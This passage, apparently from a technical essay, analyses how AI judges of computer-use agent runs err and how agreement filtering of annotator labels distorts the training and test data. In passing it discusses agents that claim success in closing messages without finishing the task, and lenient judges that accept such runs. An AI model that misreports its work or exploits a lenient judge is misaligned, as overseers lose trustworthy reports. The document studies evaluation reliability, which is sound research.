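| No agent reasoning | 11.6% | −1.8 points |
| No agent reasoning or actions | 22.7% | −7.2 points |

In the first two rows, accuracy hardly moves although at least one verdict in 20 changes. Let $n_+$ be the number of verdicts that change from wrong to right, $n_-$ the number that change from right to wrong, and $N$ the number of runs. Then

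$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

Corrections and new errors add up in the first expression and cancel in the second. On 1,019 runs, a flip rate of 8% means about 82 changed verdicts. If 43 are corrections and 39 are new errors, accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the net difference is typically about nine verdicts ($\sqrt{82}$), or less than one point.

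Such changes mostly average out when someone ranks agents by success rate, but not in a training set, because each label is used individually.

Chance also affects more runs than the flip rate suggests. If a judge accepts a run with probability $p$, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A flip rate of 8% therefore means that the verdicts on at least 16% of runs depend on chance. If the share is exactly 16%, the judge accepts each of those runs with probability one half.

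With the randomness turned off, the model tends to return the same verdict every time, but these cases remain uncertain. The flips in the second row of the table happened at this setting, so a run's label could depend on whether the developer supplied three screenshots or five.

Sun and colleagues point out that these flips are no more frequent than those from random sampling, but the two have different causes. A developer can average over random samples, whereas a choice of screenshots applies to the whole dataset.

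More elaborate judges also introduce variation. Rosset and colleagues' verifier writes new criteria on every attempt, and its kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts. The researchers had to run each version several times to tell an improvement from chance.

### Repeatable and wrong

A judge can also make the same mistake every time. With two possible verdicts, the error rate equals the share of runs that the judge gets wrong on both attempts plus half the flip rate:

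$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{wrong twice}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{flip})$$

GPT-4o was wrong on 19% of the OSReward runs. If its flip rate was 9%, the top of the measured range, half of those flips would go from wrong to right, and it would be wrong on both of two attempts for $19 - 4.5 = 14.5$% of runs. About three-quarters of its errors would therefore recur on a second attempt. The search-engine run could easily be one of these, because the dot beside DuckDuckGo and the closing message would still be there.

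For the same reason, repeated attempts by one judge add little. When Sun and colleagues gave the single-call judge in the *VeriCUA* comparison ten attempts per run, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.5% on OSReward and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard runs. More reasoning also helps good judges only slightly. In the *OSReward* tests, Sun and colleagues ran models at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level improved the weakest model by 2.8 points and the strongest by 0.4.

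Combining different models would help more if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three judges that are each right 89.5% of the time would then be right about 97% of the time. In practice, a vote among the top three judges on OSReward beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost.

The top judges agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, and judges from the same developer agree only slightly more than judges from different ones. This kappa alone is weaker evidence of shared errors than the disappointing vote. Two judges that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of runs even if their errors were independent. With roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, that agreement gives a kappa of 0.64.

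Sun and colleagues also found that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs. This is less promising than it sounds, because a pool with both very lenient and very strict judges will nearly always include the right verdict. The figure does not show which judge to believe, and a majority vote cannot show that either.

### How many screenshots a judge needs

Two of the studies appear to conflict on whether more screenshots improve verdicts. *SEAgent* tested GPT-4o on runs from the 339 feasible OSWorld tasks, with OSWorld's scripts as the reference. GPT-4o's precision was 46.3% with only the last screenshot and 74.6% with all of them. *OSReward* varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen, and accuracy fluctuated by two or three points without a trend.

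The main difference is probably the text the judges received. SEAgent's printed prompt leaves out the agent's actions and reasoning, so a judge with one screenshot would have no record of earlier steps. The judges in the other study always received the full text, and an extra screenshot often repeated information already in it.

SEAgent's results on AgentRewardBench fit this explanation. GPT-4o's precision there was 68.1% with the last screenshot and 72.1% with all of them, a gain of four points instead of 28. Lù and colleagues also report 68.1% for a GPT-4o judge that saw the last screenshot and read the agent's text. If the *SEAgent* team used the same setup or reused that figure, they compared one screenshot with text to many screenshots without it.

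The choice of measure accounts for some of the rest, because a few wrongly accepted runs lower precision sharply when successes are rare. If 20% of the OSWorld runs succeeded, the rise in precision would correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 78% to 91%, which is still large.

Judges were also less accurate on long runs. When Sun and colleagues applied eight judges from the *OSReward* study to OSWorld, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the fact that the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm everything a long task required. In the *VeriCUA* experiments, Sun and colleagues also found that more final frames improved a single-call judge on the hard runs but made only a modest difference on the full set.

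Since SEAgent's training annotations came from GPT-4o with all screenshots, its recalls in that setup would be useful to know. The *SEAgent* paper gives precision $P$ and the negative predictive value $V$, the share of rejected runs that truly failed, which was 95.2%. The recalls follow once the share of successful runs, $b$, is known. The share of accepted runs, $q$, must satisfy

$$b = qP + (1-q)(1-V)$$

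The paper does not state $b$. If $b$ is 20%, $q$ is about 22%, success recall is $qP/b$, or 81%, and failure recall is $(1-q)V/(1-b)$, or 93%. Any value of $b$ from 15% to 30% gives a failure recall between 87% and 96%. The next table compares this estimate with GPT-4o's results when given other inputs.

| Runs | What GPT-4o received | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | Last five screenshots, actions and reasoning | 96.8% | 69.0% |
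| AgentRewardBench | Text description of the final page, actions and reasoning | 83.1% | About 86% |
| CUAVerifierBench, 140 runs | Up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer | 76% | 55% |
| CUAVerifierBench, 106 runs | Up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer | 88% | 40% |
| SEAgent's test on OSWorld | All screenshots | About 81%, if 20% of runs succeeded | About 93%, if 20% of runs succeeded |

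GPT-4o's leniency varies. The two CUAVerifierBench rows show that providing many screenshots is not enough to prevent leniency. SEAgent's strict prompt, which apparently withholds the agent's closing claim, may have done more to prevent it. The agents in SEAgent's test were also fairly weak, so many of their failures may have been easy to see. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes, and the reference scripts are themselves sometimes wrong.

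The last of the five rows is the closest match to the 860 training annotations, with the same annotator, benchmark and two agents. If fewer than about 28% of the runs succeeded, this row suggests that GPT-4o misjudged a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones, the opposite of its behavior on OSReward.

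## How the filter changes the training distribution

The agreement filter deletes the annotator's mistakes. This shrinks the training set, and it also changes the mix of runs unless the annotator is equally likely to make a mistake on every kind of run. GPT-4o made most of its OSReward errors on the hard runs, so filtering its annotations would mostly delete hard runs. A developer can calculate the size of the shift from the annotator's error rates, without training a model.

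### The retention formula

Let $x$ be the record of a run, $y$ its benchmark label and $a$ the annotator's verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before filtering, the combination of record $x$ and label $y$ has probability $p(x,y)$. The filter keeps it if $a = y$, which happens with probability

$$r(x,y) = P(a = y \mid x, y)$$

This is the annotator's accuracy on that kind of case. The retained distribution is

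$$q(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)\, r(x,y)}{R}, \qquad R = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, r(x,y)$$

where $R$ is both the annotator's overall accuracy and the overall retention rate. Filtering therefore multiplies each case's share of the data by the annotator's accuracy on it, divided by the average accuracy. Suppose an annotator is right 81% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on one kind of run. That kind shrinks to about a fifth of its former share ($0.17/0.81 = 0.21$). A kind of run that the annotator always judges correctly gains 23% ($1/0.81 = 1.23$), although nobody collected more of it.

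Adding up all the successes and all the failures gives the effect on the class mix. If a share $\pi$ of the runs succeeded, and the annotator has success recall $s$ and failure recall $f$, the share of successes after filtering is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same result is easier to use as odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{s}{f}$$

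The two recalls affect the class mix only through their ratio. If an annotator has 60% recall on both classes, the filter removes 40% of the data and leaves the class mix unchanged. Filtering with a lenient annotator ($s > f$) raises the share of successes, and filtering with a strict one ($s < f$) lowers it. Both formulas also hold within any group of runs, such as long runs or runs on one website, using that group's values of $\pi$, $s$ and $f$.

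### A worked example

Nobody has published the make-up of an agent dataset before and after an agreement filter, but the OSReward results allow an estimate. The numbers below are calculated from the rates Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, and are not results they reported. The calculation uses human labels in place of a checker's.

| Group | Runs before | Share before | Runs kept | Retention rate | Share after |
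|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard failures | 198 | 19% | 34 | 17% | 4% |
| Hard successes | 86 | 8% | 78 | 91% | 9% |
| Other failures | 381 | 37% | 365 | 96% | 44% |
| Other successes | 354 | 35% | 348 | 98% | 42% |
| All | 1,019 | 100% | 825 | 81% | 100% |

The filter raises the share of successes in the data from 43% to about 52%. A developer who checked only this number would probably be pleased, because the filtered set is closer to an even split.

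The filter mostly removes hard failures. It keeps only 34 of 198, compared with 96% of other failures, so hard failures drop from 34% of all failures to 8.5%. Hard runs as a whole fall from 28% of the data to about 14%, and the share of them that are successes rises from 30% to about 70%. The success rate among the other runs barely changes, staying between 48% and 49%.

These 198 hard failures include many false successes, which are the most important runs to train a judge model to reject. The filter keeps many failed runs, but GPT-4o labeled nearly all of them as failures.

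The 30% figure is partly a design choice. Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set and returned 89 of them to the full set, in some cases to keep the mix of outcomes at a target. But filtering with GPT-4o multiplies the odds of success by about 5.3 ($0.907/0.172$) among runs of this difficulty, whatever their mix of outcomes, compared with 1.4 on the full set. Most of the hard runs were selected because people disagreed about them, not because GPT-4o misjudged them, so the concentration of errors in the hard set is not circular either.

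A different annotator would distort the same 1,019 runs differently:

| Annotator | Successes among all runs | Successes among hard runs | Hard runs in the data | Hard failures among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 43% | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62% | 97% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 70% | 14% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 30% | 22% | 27% |

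With the strict GPT-5.2, the filter mainly removes hard successes, keeping only 26 of 86. A judge trained on the filtered data would have few examples of runs that succeeded by an unusual route or without visible confirmation. Claude Opus 4.8 is about equally accurate on successes and failures, so the filter hardly changes the mix of the two. But it still removes about 30% of the hard runs, compared with roughly 3% of the others, which shifts the dataset toward easier runs.

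Besides difficulty, the filter can skew the data by outcome and run length. When Sun and colleagues tested eight judges on OSWorld, 88% of the judges' errors were accepting runs that OSWorld's own checkers had failed. If a developer used those judges as annotators, 88% of the discarded annotations would belong to failed runs. The judges also missed long failures more often than short ones, so the filter would keep 80% of failures with up to 16 steps and 63% of longer ones. An even split between short and long failures would become 56% short and 44% long.

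Judges catch planning mistakes more readily than mistakes in reading the screen, so the filtered data would also contain too many failures visible in the agent's text and too few that require a close look at the screenshots. Training on this data would do less to teach a judge model to examine screenshots closely.

### An estimate for SEAgent

The *SEAgent* filter may have shifted the data in the opposite direction, toward failures. GPT-4o correctly labeled an estimated 81% of successes and 93% of failures. If 20% of the OSWorld runs succeeded, its overall accuracy would be about 91%, and keeping only the correct labels would lower the share of successes from 20% to 18%.

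If GPT-4o was equally accurate on the Chrome runs in the training set and annotated each run once, it produced about 950 annotations, of which the filter removed about 90 and kept 860. The original total would be roughly 930 to 980 for success rates between 15% and 30%. On this estimate, the filter had little effect on the class mix. But the 90 discarded runs could still include most of the deceptive ones, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

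### When the record does not settle the outcome

The filter changes how often each kind of run appears in the training data. It may also change the answer the judge model learns for a given run, depending on how much the record shows.

Suppose first that the record always determines the outcome. In the search-engine example, an attentive reader can see that the agent never clicked the confirmation button, so every run with that record failed. The filter can make such runs rare, but the ones it keeps are labeled correctly. Thus $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ and only the distribution of $x$ changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. A sufficiently flexible judge with unlimited data would still learn the right verdict for every record that remains. With 860 examples, though, it may see very few of the rare ones. If the annotator accepts a certain kind of failed run every time, then $r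 = 0$ and the filter removes all such runs, however large the dataset. The judge then has to extrapolate from failures that look different.

In a variant of the example, the agent does click the confirmation button, but the record ends before the window closes. In some runs the click registered and Chrome saved the setting, while in others it missed by a few pixels. The screenshots look the same, and only the settings file shows the difference. If 60% of these runs succeeded and the annotator accepts 90% of all the runs, it accepts successes and failures at the same 90% rate because it cannot see the settings file. Out of 100 runs, the filter keeps the 54 accepted successes and the 4 rejected failures, so 93% of the retained labels are successes.

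In general, let $p = P(y=1 \mid x)$ be the real chance that a run with this record succeeded and $\alpha = P(a=1 \mid x)$ the chance that the annotator accepts it. The retained chance of success is

$$q(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p\alpha}{p\alpha + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

Each retained label is correct for its own run. Together, however, they teach the judge that this record means success 93% of the time, when the real figure is 60%. The table shows how the result depends on the annotator when $p = 0.6$:

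| Annotator accepts | Share of successes after filtering |
|---|---|
| 30% of these runs | 39% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% |

The filter leaves the labels unbiased only when the annotator accepts or rejects at random with equal probability. Even an annotator whose acceptance rate matches the real chance of success, say 60%, makes the judge overconfident, because the evidence in the record affects the kept labels twice, through the real outcomes and through the annotator's reading. If the annotator always returns the same verdict, all the kept examples have the same label.

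The bias can also reverse the best verdict. Most retained labels are successes whenever $p > 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a judge trained on filtered data can be expected to accept any run with more than a 10% chance of having succeeded. For runs with a 40% chance, 86% of the retained labels are successes.

The judge model's input determines which situation applies, and both can occur in the same dataset. OSReward's human annotators read every screenshot and could determine most outcomes from them. The models received only the last five, so some outcomes that were clear to the annotators would have been uncertain from that input. OSWorld's checkers inspect files and settings that may never appear on screen, so some uncertainty can remain even with all the screenshots.

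A similar problem arises when the record contains the answer but the judge can't always extract it. Suppose a small model can recognize that a run is confusing but can't determine whether it succeeded. Before filtering, its best guess for OSReward's hard runs would be failure, which is right 70% of the time. After filtering with GPT-4o, the best guess based on the training data would be success.

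### Why more data does not help

Enlarging the dataset does not remove such distortions, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The paper studies language datasets in which single words help predict the answer. In a dataset of sentence pairs, for instance, the word "nobody" strongly signals that the two sentences contradict each other, and a model can use this clue without understanding either sentence.

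They described the bias of the people who create such data as rejection sampling. The collector draws an example from a fair pool in which a feature, such as a particular word, appears equally often with both labels. If the feature appears with label 0, the collector rejects the example with probability $r_i$ and draws again. All the examples with label 1 survive, along with a share $1 - r_i$ of those with label 0. Among retained examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is therefore

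$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r_i)} = \frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

It equals one half without any bias and approaches 1 as $r_i$ approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues present this rejection process only as an approximation of the effects of human bias, since nobody collects data this way, but the agreement filter actually does reject examples. Their expression is the class-mix formula from above with $\pi = \tfrac12$, $s = 1$ and $f = 1 - r_i$.

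For example, the feature could be a closing message that claims success. If half of the runs with such a message succeeded, and the annotator accepts all of those and 31% of the failed ones, then $r_i = 0.31$. The filter removes the failed runs that the annotator accepted, so successes make up 59% of what remains. If the annotator accepts 83% of the failed runs, as GPT-4o did on the hard set, successes make up 85%.

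The number of examples, $n$, does not appear in the formula and affects only the random error around the result, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 retained runs, the observed share of successes would typically fall within five percentage points of 59%, so a developer could easily mistake the excess for chance. With 10,000 runs, it would typically fall within half a point. A larger dataset therefore estimates the wrong share more precisely, and it gives a model trained on it stronger statistical evidence that the closing message is reliable.

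Gardner and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. The full set of sentence pairs contained many words with a statistically detectable link to one answer. A random sample of about a quarter of the set contained far fewer, presumably because the smaller sample provided less evidence of the links, which were just as strong. Models also learned these links. After fine-tuning on the full set, a model given only a single word assigned the associated answer 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for strongly linked words than for weakly linked ones. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers note, so the size of the effect may differ in whole sentences.

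Their starting assumption, that no single feature should predict the answer, is too strong for agent runs, where a crash on the last screen is a good reason to expect failure. But the argument about sample size doesn't depend on that assumption, because filtering distorts the strength of a legitimate association in the same way.

According to one informal analysis, adding more annotators averages out unrelated biases but not shared ones. For trajectories, this would probably help only a little, since even strong judges tend to fail on the same runs.

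### A theorem that seems to clear the filter

One theoretical result appears to contradict all of this. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked when a classifier can learn from labels that another model wrote. In their setup, a model labels real inputs and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A selection step then keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, they proved, a linear classifier trained on the selected examples matches the best possible classifier everywhere if

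$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and is wrong everywhere if $\varepsilon$ exceeds that threshold. As long as the benchmark labels are right, the agreement filter keeps every correct verdict and no wrong one, so $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The threshold is then 1, and any annotator that is not always wrong would be good enough. Even GPT-4o's 83% error rate on hard failures would do no harm.

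The theorem's conclusion depends on assumptions that rule out the shifts in the worked example. The simplified version has the same number of examples in each class and the same error rate for both, so selection cannot change the class mix. It also assumes that any two examples of the same class are about equally similar. A class therefore cannot contain a group like the false successes, which are failures that resemble successes, and it does not matter which members of a class the filter removes.

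Feng and colleagues also ran simulations with finite data in which the labeling model's errors did depend on the input, and perfect selection still matched training on clean labels. The two classes were simple clouds of points with a flat boundary between them, and the classifier could draw only flat boundaries. It could therefore place the boundary correctly from the remaining points, even in regions where the filter had removed some. A judge model may not be able to learn what a false success looks like from failures that are easy to recognize.

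Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, criticize the earlier theory on related grounds. They object that treating synthetic data as examples with random label noise ignores how a real model's errors depend on the input. In their own analysis, a model generates data for a linear regression, a verifier rejects the points that conflict with its beliefs, and the next model trains on the rest. They split the resulting error into three parts:

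- *Synthetic variance*, the random error from drawing a limited number of synthetic examples, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.
- *Verification variance*, the uncertainty that remains from the small real dataset behind the original model. Filtering reduces it.
- *Verification bias*, the systematic pull toward the verifier's mistaken beliefs. Generating more examples does not reduce it.

Filtering helps when it reduces variance enough to outweigh the bias it adds. If filtering and retraining repeat for many rounds with increasing amounts of data, the model converges to the verifier's standard of correctness, whether or not that standard is accurate.

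That last result does not apply directly to the agreement filter. In the regression, the bias comes from the verifier's incorrect assumptions. A developer who filters by benchmark label treats the label as correct, and the bias comes from the annotator. In both cases, more data can remove random error but not systematic error.

In a closer parallel, Yi and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own handwritten digits after a second model had picked out the most realistic ones. To stop easy digits from crowding out the others, they kept the top 10% *of each digit*. The images improved quickly, then leveled off below the quality achieved by training on real images. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to starting with only 500 real images and partly to the second model, which rejected a disproportionate share of the variants that were harder to generate. Balancing the digits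 did not protect the unusual examples within each digit. Similarly, if a developer balanced successes and failures after filtering with GPT-4o, still only 8.5% of the failures would be hard.

A shift toward easy inputs is not always harmful. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 generate news summaries and select the ones it was most confident about. A model trained on that selection wrote better summaries than the original model. They attribute the improvement to the change in which articles the training set contained, and suggest that easily learned examples let the model improve with less data. The benefit is less obvious for a judge model, because judges already do well on easy runs and fail mostly on the hard ones that the filter removes.

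### Scores on filtered test data

The filter can also distort the test. Suppose a developer sets aside 100 of 860 filtered annotations to measure the finished judge. Every run in that test set is one that the annotator got right, so the annotator's own verdicts score 100% by construction, whatever its real accuracy. For any other judge, the expected score is

$$P(\text{judge right} \mid \text{annotator right}) = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{annotator right})}$$

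A judge's accuracy on the filtered runs equals its real accuracy only if its errors are unrelated to the annotator's. If the two tend to misjudge the same runs, the filter has removed many of the runs the judge would have gotten wrong, so its score is too high. A judge trained to imitate the annotator is especially likely to share its errors.

The next table uses the OSReward rates to give a rough idea of the size of the effect, estimating how four models would score on the 825 runs that GPT-4o judged correctly. It assumes that within each of the four groups in the worked example, another model is equally likely to be right whether or not GPT-4o was. If the models also tend to be wrong on the same runs as GPT-4o within those groups, the real inflation is larger.

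| Judge | All 1,019 runs | The 825 filtered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | About 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | About 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | About 82% |

After filtering, GPT-4o moves from third place to first. The very lenient Qwen3-VL-30B gains 13 points and the strict GPT-5.2 gains less than two, which shrinks the gap between them from 14.5 points to about three. The filtered test set favors judges that share the annotator's bias. On the hard runs alone, a judge that accepted everything would score 30% before filtering and 70% after.

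If GPT-4o annotated the filtered runs again with a flip rate of 9%, its score would fall only from 100% to about 94% ($(0.81 - 0.045)/0.81$), still far above its real accuracy of 81%.

The published evaluations of the two main systems avoid this mistake. *OSReward* tests its judges on human-labeled runs that had not passed through its consensus rule. *SEAgent* describes no agreement filter for the OSWorld runs in its test. Those runs include the Chrome tasks from which the judge's training data came, but *SEAgent* also reports separate results for professional and office software, which the judge had not seen in training.

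## What a matching verdict does not check

SEAgent's judge learned to write whole annotations, and OSWorld's score cannot confirm most of their content. The calculations above treat each annotation as only a verdict, right or wrong.

### One tested part out of eight

GPT-4o's annotation has eight parts, including the captions and the reasoning. The table shows which parts the filter tests and what each does once the judge is in use.

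| Part of the annotation | Tested? | Role in SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | Determines which reward rule applies |
| Redundant | No | In an accepted run, determines which actions earn a reward |
| First Error Step | No | In a rejected run, determines which actions earn a reward and which one training penalizes |
| Captions and reasoning | No | Come before the verdict, so the judge's verdict builds on them |
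| Optimized, Error Type, Correct Action | No | No role in the reward, but the judge learns to write them |

The reward therefore uses two untested fields directly. An annotation of a failed five-step run can blame any of the five steps and still match the label.

The order of the fields matters too. In the prompt that Sun and colleagues used for SEAgent, Correctness is the first of six fields. If GPT-4o enters False there, the remaining fields, including First Error Step, require a matching mistake. GPT-4o may supply one even if its reasoning never clearly identified any.

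Fine-tuning on text normally gives every token, or word fragment, equal weight. If an annotation is 400 tokens long, the verdict is roughly one token, and the judge learns from the other 399 even though nobody checked them. SEAgent also generates new practice tasks from the judge's descriptions of screen changes, which the judge learned to write from the 1,000 unfiltered examples.

### Agreement by luck

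Call a rationale sound if it reads the screens correctly and derives its verdict from evidence that settles the question. Suppose a share $g$ of rationales is sound and always leads to the right verdict, while an unsound rationale matches the label with probability $c$. The filter keeps all the sound rationales and a share $c$ of the others, so unsound ones make up

$$\frac{(1-g)\,c}{g + (1-g)\,c}$$

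of the training set. With $g = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, this is $0.15/0.85$, or about 18%. The filter has removed half of the unsound rationales and lowered their share from 30% to 18%.

The form of the answer has a large effect on $c$. Someone who guesses a number will almost never hit the right one, but a guess between success and failure is often right. The table keeps $g$ at 0.7:

| Answer that the rationale must match | $c$ | Unsound share after filtering |
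|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| One of five options, as in CommonsenseQA | 0.2 | 8% |
| Success or failure, with an even guess | 0.5 | 18% |
| Success, with an annotator that accepts 90% of runs when its reasoning is unsound | 0.9 | 28% |
| Failure, with the same annotator | 0.1 | 4% |

The last two rows show the effect of leniency. Suppose the agent in the search-engine example clicked the confirmation button, but the annotator judged the task complete only because the agent had reported success. The verdict is right, so the filter keeps the rationale even though it doesn't address whether the button was clicked. When the agent skips the button, the same rationale leads to a wrong verdict and the filter deletes it. The judge model's training data therefore includes this shortcut only in cases where it led to the right verdict.

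Nobody has published $g$ for GPT-4o's annotations, but its two recalls allow a rough estimate. Suppose that unsound rationales accept a share $a$ of runs, whether or not the runs succeeded. Success recall is then $s = g + (1-g)a$ and failure recall is $f = g + (1-g)(1-a)$. Adding the two gives

$$g = s + f - 1$$

The next table applies this to the recalls Sun and colleagues measured on OSReward and to the earlier estimate, based on an assumed 20% success rate, for SEAgent's test on OSWorld.

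| Runs | Sound before filtering | Unsound among kept successes | Unsound among kept failures | Unsound among all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | 66% | 32% | 5% | 19% |
| SEAgent's test on OSWorld | 74% | 9% | 20% | 18% |

The overall share of unsound rationales is almost the same in both cases, but they mostly accompany successes on OSReward and would mostly accompany failures in SEAgent's setup. On failures, SEAgent's judge is also trained to name the first error.

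The table's figures are estimates from a simple model. An annotator with weak reasoning can still rely on clues that correlate with success, such as a confident closing message, and if it does, the share of matching verdicts that rest on unsound reasoning is higher than the table shows. Deceptive runs lower that share, because weak reasoning does worse than chance on them.

### Outcomes and steps come apart

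The untested fields matter more because a run's outcome does not reveal the quality of its steps. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides human labels for the outcomes of 272 runs on OSWorld tasks and for the quality of 346 single actions. Annotators labeled 182 actions good, meaning that they raise the chance that the run will succeed, and 164 bad, meaning that they lower it. The annotators looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. They deliberately included bad actions from successful runs, where the agent later recovered, and good actions from failed runs.

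The paper overstates the separation between success and step correctness when it calls them orthogonal, because its own definition ties a step's quality to the chance of success. The labels show that a run's outcome and the correctness of its steps can differ, but the paper doesn't report how many of the bad actions came from successful runs, so the labels don't establish how often this happens.

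Lin and colleagues largely left out redundant actions because people found them much harder to identify reliably than harmful ones. SEAgent's judge has to identify redundant actions, and its answer determines where the reward stops in a successful run.

They also tested SEAgent's finished judge on the labeled actions. With the same prompt, its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 55.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. Calling every action good would have scored 52.6%. Training made the judge stricter but no better at telling good actions from bad ones. It caught 62% of the bad actions, up from 43%, but recognized only 48% of the good ones, down from 67%.

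Lin and colleagues attribute the judge's weak results to its training data, which came only from Chrome. But the judge did not clearly beat its base model on the 48 Chrome actions either. Its "good" labels were right slightly more often than the base model's (60% against 57%) and its "bad" labels less often (57% against 69%), though 48 actions are too few to prove much. The test also cannot separate the effects of errors in GPT-4o's untested fields from the limits of a small model trained on 860 examples.

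The errors of a stronger judge show how a correct verdict can accompany a wrong assessment of a step. When Lin and colleagues examined 53 mistakes by GLM-4.5V, a large open model, 17% came from misreading what the agent had done. SEAgent's prompt makes the model infer actions from consecutive screenshots, and in one case it concluded that the agent had never confirmed a dialog, although the agent had clicked "OK". The run succeeded, so an agreement filter would have caught the mistake. If the agent had clicked "OK" and then failed for some other reason, the same misreading would have passed the filter, and the judge would have learned to blame the wrong step.

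Some runs fail without a wrong step, for example because a product is out of stock or a login page blocks the agent. For this reason, Rosset and colleagues score how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. By their verifier's count, the small agent Fara-7B worked well in 39.6% of its runs on one web benchmark but reached the goal in only 23.2%. For GPT-5, the figures were 63.5% and 39.9%. SEAgent's published reward rules have no case for a failed run without an error, so an annotation that invents an error fits them better than one that correctly reports none.

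Step quality is also harder for people to judge than success. When two annotators assessed the same runs for Rosset and colleagues, their kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 on outcomes but only 0.36 to 0.45 on the quality of the work. Human step labels would therefore be a noisier reference than success labels, even if a developer paid for them.

### How well current judges find bad steps

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAStepBench, the largest set of human step labels for computer use, built from 278 runs in 177 applications. Each of its 5,634 steps is labeled, but only about 500 are errors, so a judge that called every step correct would be 91% accurate. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* warns about this and also reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, for detecting error steps.

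A pair of strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, achieved the best step score in the paper, with an F1 of 45.7 on steps and 74.9 on whole runs. A judge based on GPT-5-mini scored 37.9 on steps and 68.5 on runs. GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, did better on runs, at 77.9, but gave no step labels. Run scores are higher than step scores partly because a trivial judge does better on runs. About half the runs succeeded, judging from a human expert's published results, so a judge that accepted every run would score roughly 69, while one that called every step an error would score only 16 on steps.

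The DeepSeek and Gemini pair found 43% of the error steps (recall), and slightly fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors (precision). These runs are hard, because Wan and colleagues kept those whose outcome their own pipeline could not determine with confidence. Lucky verdicts are also most likely on runs like these.

### Right answers with wrong steps in mathematics

The best measurements of what a correct final answer leaves unchecked come from mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% that did not meet this requirement. The table covers only solutions with the right final answer.

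| Problems | Solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The value of $c$ depends on how flawed reasoning goes wrong as well as on the number of possible answers. A guess at a number almost never matches, so $c$ should be close to zero for numerical answers, and the filter does work well on grade-school problems. On harder problems, a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, for instance by assuming something it should have proved. If models reached the right answer on 40% of the Omni-MATH problems, about a quarter of all flawed solutions would end in the right answer ($0.207/0.807$).

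The solutions come from 2024 models, and newer models make fewer mistakes on these problems. The rise in mistakes with difficulty is more likely to carry over, since Zheng and colleagues found it for every model they tested. If it does, the matching rationales on long and confusing runs in an agent dataset would deserve the least trust. Sun and colleagues report no comparable human check of the rationales behind SEAgent's 860 matching verdicts.

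*ProcessBench* also tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers can train these models without human step labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. On the harder problems, the available process reward models did worse than one that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. The models differ in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

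*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison on the same test, with several models trained in one shared setup. The model trained on pseudo-labels, an automatic substitute for step annotations, had a very low F1. A model with large-scale step supervision did best overall. Labels inferred without looking at the steps are therefore a poor guide to where an error occurred, at least in mathematics.

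### Explanations written with hindsight

An annotator can also write a convincing explanation because it knows how the run ended. In the search-engine example, suppose the agent first opens the privacy settings, finds nothing there and then goes to the right page. An annotator that has seen the whole run may call the detour a mistake, although nothing on the screen at that point ruled out the privacy settings.

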